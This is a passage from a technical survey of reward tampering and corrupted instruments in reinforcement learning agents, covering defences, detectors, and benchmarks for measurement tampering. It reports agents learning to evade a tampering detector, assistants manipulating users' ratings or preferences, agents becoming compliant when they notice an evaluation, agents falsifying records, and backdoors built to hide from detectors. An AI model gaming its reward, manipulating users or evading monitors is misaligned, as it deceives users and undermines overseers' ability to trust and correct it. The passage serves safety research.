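A fixed evaluator also goes out of date. A frozen model of someone's preferences keeps rewarding what that person used to want, so freezing the evaluator suits cases in which designers expect those preferences to change little. An agent that finds new strategies creates a similar problem even if nobody's preferences change, because it can reach situations unlike any in the evaluator's training data.

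### Evaluators with their own training task

Inverse dynamics protects the curiosity encoder by training it on a task whose answers it cannot change. Human ratings can do the same for a reward model. If the model is trained only to match the ratings, raising or lowering the agent's score does not in itself reduce the model's training loss. But this protects the reward only while the agent cannot influence the ratings or which cases people rate.

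Uesato and colleagues describe how this could fail in a personal assistant that regularly asks its user for satisfaction ratings. The assistant might learn to make the user more inclined to give high ratings, or to change the user's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. The user would answer honestly and the reward model could fit every answer, but the ratings would no longer measure how useful the assistant is by the user's original standards.

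To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues consider agents that work out what the reward function would have become if they had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid, that policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent can predict that the user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds and has no reason to manipulate what the user actually does. But it may also ignore a real correction that would not have happened under the safe policy.

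An agent can also treat the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward function that it cannot change. It then has a reason to seek more informative feedback, and in the grid it visits the user as soon as possible. The designer has to specify in advance how feedback relates to what the user wants, including what feedback looks like after tampering. If that specification is wrong, the agent may draw the wrong conclusions or dismiss a valid correction. Even if the specification is right, the agent might press the user for information in unwelcome ways.

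Heath tested a learned evaluator in Camera Dropbox. He trained two classifiers on examples of behaviour, one to estimate the probability that the agent was doing the task as intended and one to estimate the probability that it was cheating, and used the difference as approval. The agent could not influence the examples. The results for the best run, compared with the results that the MONA team had released for the same environment, were:

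| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero for learned approval is weak evidence of safety, because the agent did very little that was useful. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and attributes the poor performance to insufficient training. An agent that has barely learned the task has probably had little chance to discover the evaluator's weaknesses.

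### Penalties for signs of tampering

The remaining protection for encoders is a penalty on features that vary too little. For an agent that can act on its instrument, the nearest counterpart is a penalty on behaviour that looks like tampering. In REALab, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering from labelled examples. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward proportional to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that estimate exceeded 50%.

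The detector looked reliable before anyone trained against it. On an ordinary agent it had not seen, it caught every episode that contained tampering. When the researchers added the penalty to an agent with nothing to gain from tampering, the rate fell from 6% to 2%.

But an agent whose observed reward did depend on the blocks eventually learned to evade the detector. It moved each of the two blocks a little at a time instead of pushing one block the whole way. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without setting off the detector. The 84% tampering rate is no better than the 78% for ordinary training, which varied by about 20 percentage points between runs.

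Tampering has no signature that the designer can calculate exactly, so a detector has to generalise from examples, and training rewards the agent for finding cases where the detector generalises badly. A variance penalty doesn't have this weakness, because the designer can calculate the variance of the features exactly, although irrelevant features can also satisfy the penalty.

The table pairs each fix for the encoder with its counterparts. The stop-gradient has several counterparts because there are several ways to ignore an action's effect on the instrument.

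| Fix for the encoder | Counterpart for an acting agent | Route that the counterpart closes | Main assumption | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | None: the same stop-gradient | Gradient route only | Only training updates change the instrument | In the ten-step example, tampering still earns 40 |
| Stop-gradient | Current-RF optimisation | Action route through the reward function | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and its inputs are genuine | Faked inputs; a TI-considering agent avoids correction |
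| Stop-gradient | Decoupled approval | Action route from an action to its own rating | Approval is accurate, and corruption affects all queries equally | Self-aggrandising actions |
| Stop-gradient | Path-specific objective | Action route through anything marked as delicate | Side effects are harmless, and the designer can estimate the default | User preferences drifted without any incentive |
| Stop-gradient | MONA | Action route over several steps | Approval does not depend on observed outcomes | Cheating within one step; signals to a frozen decision-maker |
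| Frozen encoder | Fixed reward model | Gradient route, and action route through the evaluator's training data | Inputs are genuine and the evaluator stays up to date | Faked inputs; errors that further training exploits |
| Separate training task | Reward model trained on independent labels | Gradient route from the agent's score to the evaluator | The agent cannot influence the labels or the choice of cases | Users whose preferences the agent has shifted |
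| Variance penalty | Penalty for detected tampering | Action route, but only for tampering that the detector recognises | The detector still works when agents train against it | The agent moved both blocks in small steps |

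## How can a corrupted instrument be noticed?

An encoder is easier to inspect than an agent because its designer can feed it any observation, read all the features it outputs, and compare them with what was on the screen. But the usual checks can all miss a partial collapse, in which the encoder loses only some of the distinctions between observations.

### Checks on the encoder

The quickest check is the variance of each feature, meaning its average squared distance from its mean over a batch of observations. In the two-state world, a feature that is 1 in one state and −1 in the other has a variance of 1, while a constant feature has a variance of 0, so complete collapse is easy to detect. But the check would miss a partial collapse into 288 copies of one feature that still varies.

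Effective rank detects such copies by estimating how many independent directions the features really use. One common definition starts from the variances along those directions, which are the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and then

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Effective rank is n if n directions have equal shares and 1 if one direction has everything. The shares don't depend on the overall size of the features, so effective rank cannot detect uniform shrinking, and it makes sense to track variance as well.

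A designer can also test whether the features retain a known fact, such as whether a door is open, by training a small network, called a probe, to recover it from the features alone. The encoder stays fixed while the probe trains. If the probe does no better than guessing on new observations, the features have probably lost the fact, or they represent it in a form too complicated for a small network to recover.

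The three lamps from earlier (one always switches, one switches nine times in ten, and one follows a coin toss) show how the checks differ:

| Change to the encoder | Total variance | Effective rank | Lamps a probe can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | All three |
| All features shrink to a tenth | 0.03 | 3 | All three |
| The second feature becomes a copy of the first | 3 | 1.9 | Always-switching and coin-toss |
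| The coin-toss feature disappears | 2 | 2 | The two that switch by a rule |
| The always-switching feature disappears | 2 | 2 | Nine-in-ten and coin-toss |
| An unrelated flickering light replaces the always-switching lamp | 3 | 3 | Nine-in-ten and coin-toss |

Variance and effective rank are the same whether the encoder loses the coin toss, which may do no harm, or loses the always-switching lamp too early, which does. In the last row, both measures look perfect although the encoder has lost a pattern that the agent could have learned. The problem grows with the number of features. If an encoder has 288 equally strong, independent features and loses the one for a door, its effective rank drops from 288 to 287, which is easy to mistake for sampling noise.

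A probe would reveal that the encoder has lost information about the door, but only if someone thought to test for it. Accuracy can mislead when a fact is rare. If the door is open in 1% of observations, a probe that always answers "closed" is right 99% of the time, so the designer should test it on equal numbers of open and closed doors. Probes can also miss a partial loss. When a lamp's feature has shrunk to a tenth of its size, a probe can still recover the lamp's state by multiplying by ten, but errors about that lamp now contribute only a hundredth as much to the reward.

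Counting the rooms an agent visits does not rely on the encoder's features. Burda and colleagues did this for agents trained on Montezuma's Revenge with curiosity alone. The room count played no part in training, so the agents were not directly optimising it. One run found 21 rooms. Guo and colleagues report that BYOL-Explore visited more than 20 on average under similar conditions. Agents whose encoders had collapsed completely would be unlikely to visit that many rooms.

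However, room counts also depend on things other than the encoder. Burda and colleagues' agents found more rooms when the curiosity reward continued past "game over" than when it stopped there, and the number rose again when later rewards were given more weight. The encoder therefore may not be the cause of a low count. An agent with a partly collapsed encoder can also reach a high count, because it can travel widely even if its features leave out the objects it passes. The DM-HARD-8 agents with random features, for example, were good at moving around but not at using objects.

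### A reward curve that looks normal

Many designers watch the reward during training, but routine normalization can hide the fault. Prediction errors vary a lot in size between games and over time, so Burda and colleagues divide each curiosity reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the curiosity returns, which are discounted sums of future rewards. Guo and colleagues use a similar estimate for the rewards themselves.

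The effect on a shrinking encoder follows from the formula, although it is a calculation and not a reported experiment. If the feature in the two-state world shrinks to a tenth and the predictor adjusts, the errors for switching and for staying put both fall by a factor of a hundred, but so does their standard deviation:

| Size of the feature | Reward for a switch | Reward for staying put | Standard deviation | Rewards after division |
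|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.96 | 0.042 and 3.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0324 | 0.0096 | 0.042 and 3.375 |

Returns scale in the same way as rewards, so the result holds for both versions. It also holds after a further step in BYOL-Explore, which subtracts the running mean from the normalised rewards and sets negative values to zero. The two rewards then become 0 and 3 in both rows.

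The running estimate needs time to adapt, so a sudden shrinkage would cause a visible dip. A gradual one might not. If the raw rewards shrink by 0.1% per update and the estimate keeps 99% of its old value each time, the normalised rewards settle about 10% below their proper level and stay there. Meanwhile, the raw rewards fall a hundredfold in about 4,600 updates. (An estimate that averages over the whole of training would adapt more slowly, and the decline would be easier to see.)

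As long as all features shrink together, the division helps the policy by keeping its reward signal useful. But when the features contain almost no information, the small errors that remain may be mostly jitter from the predictor's own training. Division scales this jitter up to the usual size of a reward, and only rewards of exactly zero would stay at zero. The policy then trains on noise while its reward curve looks normal.

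Designers can guard against this by recording the raw rewards or the number they divide by. In the example, that number falls from 0.96 to 0.0096. But it also falls when the predictor learns, as it should, so a better test is to divide the average raw error by the variance of the features. In the two-state world, this ratio is 1 for an untrained predictor that always guesses 0, and 0.36 once the predictor has learned all it can. It is still 0.36 after the features have shrunk (0.0036 divided by 0.01). So if the raw error falls and the ratio doesn't, the features are shrinking.

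This test can also miss partial collapse. With three lamps and a fully trained predictor, the ratio is 1.36 divided by 3, or about 0.45. If the coin-toss feature disappears, the ratio drops to 0.18, just as it might if the predictor had improved. The ratio is an average over everything the features represent, so it can look better because the hardest part is missing. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in tests on unfamiliar data. Models that are more accurate on familiar data usually also look more accurate on unfamiliar data, but this pattern can be an artefact of pooling dissimilar examples.

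### Detecting tampering when the outcome is unknown

In a simulator, the designer can check whether a door is open. But when measurement tampering makes several measurements falsely indicate success, the true outcome may be unknown in the cases that matter. Roger and colleagues built what appears to be the first benchmark for this problem.

Each of their datasets has a trusted set of simple cases, in which the measurements are certain to match the outcome, and an untrusted set of broader, harder cases. The untrusted set includes fake positives, in which every measurement is positive but the outcome is bad. A detector can use all the measurements, but it gets no true labels for the untrusted cases. Roger and colleagues compare this to an AI system that first imitates people, whose behaviour overseers understand, and then trains by reinforcement learning until the overseers can no longer follow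 what it does.

| Dataset | Outcome of interest | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still in the vault | Shine, hardness and the vault's description of its contents | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and an analysis of transactions | Three methods beat the baselines but stayed far from the ceiling |
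| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three traits of a rewritten version of the text | Two methods beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Results of 5 to 10 tests | No method clearly beat the baselines |

The ceiling is the performance of a detector trained on the true labels. Detectors give each case a score, and the benchmark measures how often a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

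Roger and colleagues start with a language model trained to predict the measurements, on the theory that it has to keep track of what really happened in order to predict them well. They then try to extract that knowledge, mostly with probes on the model's internal features:

- **Evidence of tampering:** a probe learns to separate trusted cases from untrusted ones in which the measurements conflict. A conflict suggests a failed attempt at tampering, and successful attempts may leave similar traces.
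- **Dirtiness:** a probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that the fake ones look strangest.
- **Concept erasure:** the researchers remove the direction in the features that best indicates whether all measurements are positive. They then train a probe on the trusted cases, so that it has to rely on something else.
- **Exclusion fine-tuning:** the model learns to predict whether all measurements are positive, but without the untrusted cases in which at least one is negative. This is meant to keep signs of tampering from influencing the prediction.

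The accounts of the vault results conflict. One passage says that no method came close to the ceiling, while a summary and the discussion say that the methods almost reached it. Whichever is right, the other datasets are harder. On the stories, a probe trained only on trusted cases scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rank fake positives above real ones. A rule that works on simple cases can therefore reverse the ranking on difficult ones.

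The probe for evidence of tampering did best on the stories, and it is the only probe that makes use of several measurements. But it depends on failed attempts to tamper, and the datasets on text properties and function correctness contain none that leave strong evidence. Roger and colleagues consider this unrealistic, but real cases could lack such evidence too, because an agent that tampers only when it is sure to succeed would leave no failures to learn from.

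A detector with a good AUROC also needs a threshold for raising an alarm in practice, and none of these methods supplies a calibrated one. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake positives and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. In the untrusted part of the vault training data, one positive in five is fake, so out of every 1,000 positives the detector would flag 180 fake and 80 real cases. If only one of those 1,000 were fake, it would flag about 100 real cases and probably catch the fake one.

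### Progress from 2024 to 2026

Much of the later work follows an idea from Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which predates the benchmark. Suppose a model's predictions on a set of untampered cases always look as if the diamond stayed in the vault. The detector should find the normal reason for this regularity, then test whether that reason still applies in each new case. It doesn't need to know in advance what tampering looks like.

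Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors of this kind in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models to answer correctly when a question included a name like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it included one like "Bob". The detectors learned from easy Alice questions and then had to pick out the Bob questions from a mix of difficult Alice and Bob questions. Of the detectors that had seen only trusted examples, the best averaged an AUROC of 0.85 on one model and 0.76 on the other.

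These averages combine very different results across tasks. Some detectors scored perfectly on addition for both models. On questions about city populations, the best result was 0.99 for one model and 0.58 for the other. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks. They also found that an earlier version of the test, which used only the names Alice and Bob, was generally easier, probably because detectors could identify the name without detecting any difference in reasoning.

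*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) returns to Roger and colleagues' benchmark. In the trusted set, "the diamond is there" and "all measurements are positive" are always true together, so a model trained on the labels could learn either one. ACE trains several classifiers that agree on the labelled cases and confidently disagree on some of the unlabelled ones. Ideally, one learns whether the diamond is there and another learns whether all measurements are positive. Daniels and colleagues report competitive results on the benchmark without using the untrusted measurements.

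ACE improves on the earlier methods because it needs less information. However, it assumes a minimum rate at which the classifiers should disagree, and it did poorly in tests on other datasets when the true rate was lower. For tampering, that rate depends on how often the system tampers, which an overseer usually doesn't know, though Daniels and colleagues propose a way to estimate the rate from unlabelled data. Someone must then choose the right classifier. Daniels and colleagues suggest using a few true labels from the new cases, but an overseer may be unable to get them.

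The highest detection scores come from tests on a stand-in for corrupted instruments. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) mostly studies backdoors, hidden behaviours switched on by a trigger in the input. For example, an image model might label a picture an aeroplane because it shows one, or because someone has added a small chequered pattern. To tell the two apart, the method makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and records how the loss on each case varies from copy to copy. If the loss on a new case rises and falls with the losses on trusted cases, the model is probably processing it normally.

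On language models with several types of backdoor, the method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98, even when the models had been built to hide the backdoor from detectors that read internal features. This matters because a system under pressure to avoid detection might develop similarly disguised features. But researchers planted these backdoors, and Keenan and colleagues say they use them because models that reason deceptively in natural settings are not reliably available. A score of 0.98 on backdoors isn't comparable to a result on the vault or the stories, because they measure different things.

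### Readings that stay plausible, and agents that react

Complete collapse affects every reading, so a few observations are enough to reveal it. Tampering can leave most readings correct. In the vault's untrusted training data, 40% of cases are real positives and 10% are fake, and the average measurement doesn't show which are which. Partial collapse is similar, in that the reward for an unfamiliar corridor may be quite accurate while the reward for an unfamiliar door is close to zero.

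Checking an encoder, for instance by measuring its effective rank, does not change its training unless the designer builds the check into it, such as by adding a penalty for low variance to the loss. Even if the check is not part of training, using it to select encoders can have some effect. A designer who trains fifty encoders and keeps those with the highest effective rank will also favour encoders full of varied but irrelevant features.

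An agent may react to a check without any such connection. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of AI agents' work records, gives the example of a system that notices an evaluation and becomes artificially compliant. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some records because of a second check that probably never existed. Training can also produce evasion. In REALab, an agent learned to move its blocks in small steps that the detector missed.

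Roger and colleagues' benchmark includes neither kind of reaction. The datasets are fixed, the researchers created the discrepancies, and the experiment doesn't train any system to evade the detectors. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest testing agents with an incentive to avoid detection.

### Partial collapse as a test bed

Partial collapse could supply part of what the benchmark lacks, because the corruption would come from training on a score instead of from researchers' templates. A simulator would still provide the truth in every case, and the experiments would need little compute since the networks can be small.

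To match the benchmark, an experiment would first need a counterpart to real and fake positives. For curiosity, a low reading can serve as the good result because it indicates that little remains to be learned. That reading is real for a corridor the agent has mastered, but fake for a door that the encoder has dropped and whose behaviour the predictor never learned. The researcher could tell them apart by training a separate predictor on the simulator's full state and checking how much its error on each transition can still fall.

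The trusted set could consist of simple rooms where the researcher has confirmed that the readings are correct, and the untrusted set could consist of rooms with doors, switches and other objects. The scenery would have to be mixed across the two sets, or a detector could succeed by recognising the scenery, much as the detectors in the quirky models could recognise a name. The experiment should also include harmless losses of information, such as coin-toss lamps, because a detector that flags every loss would penalise an encoder for ignoring noise.

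The researcher could control how severe the collapse is by changing the training speeds, since a learnable pattern is more likely to survive when the predictor trains much faster than the encoder. Training several encoders from different starting weights would provide multiple measurements. If the encoders lose different information, their measurements will conflict at some doors, and a detector could learn from those conflicts, as the probe for evidence of tampering does.

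Finally, the researcher could add the detector's alarm to the encoder's loss. The encoder might then keep more information about the doors, or it might lose that information in ways that no longer set off the alarm. Probes for facts that play no part in training would show which had happened. This would put the detector under the kind of optimization pressure that Roger and colleagues left for future work, although only through the gradient route.

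Tampering and partial collapse also differ in a way that no choice of settings removes. According to *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post that introduces the benchmark, an AI system that successfully tampers has information its overseer lacks, namely that the measurements are false. Most of Roger and colleagues' methods try to extract that information from the model. An encoder that has dropped a door has no comparable information to extract, so a method that works well on tampering could fail completely on partial collapse.

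Methods that look for unusual processing have a similar problem. A backdoor is an extra mechanism that becomes active in certain cases, but when an encoder ignores a door, nothing extra happens, and the networks process the door's opening like any other uneventful step. Partial collapse is therefore not just an easier version of measurement tampering, and a detector that fails on it might still be useful against an agent that tampers with its measurements.

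The test bed seems most useful for testing methods that compare several instruments, and for studying what happens when training works against a detector. It cannot show how an agent behaves when it suspects a check, because that would require an agent that can act on its instrument and has enough information about the check to respond to it.
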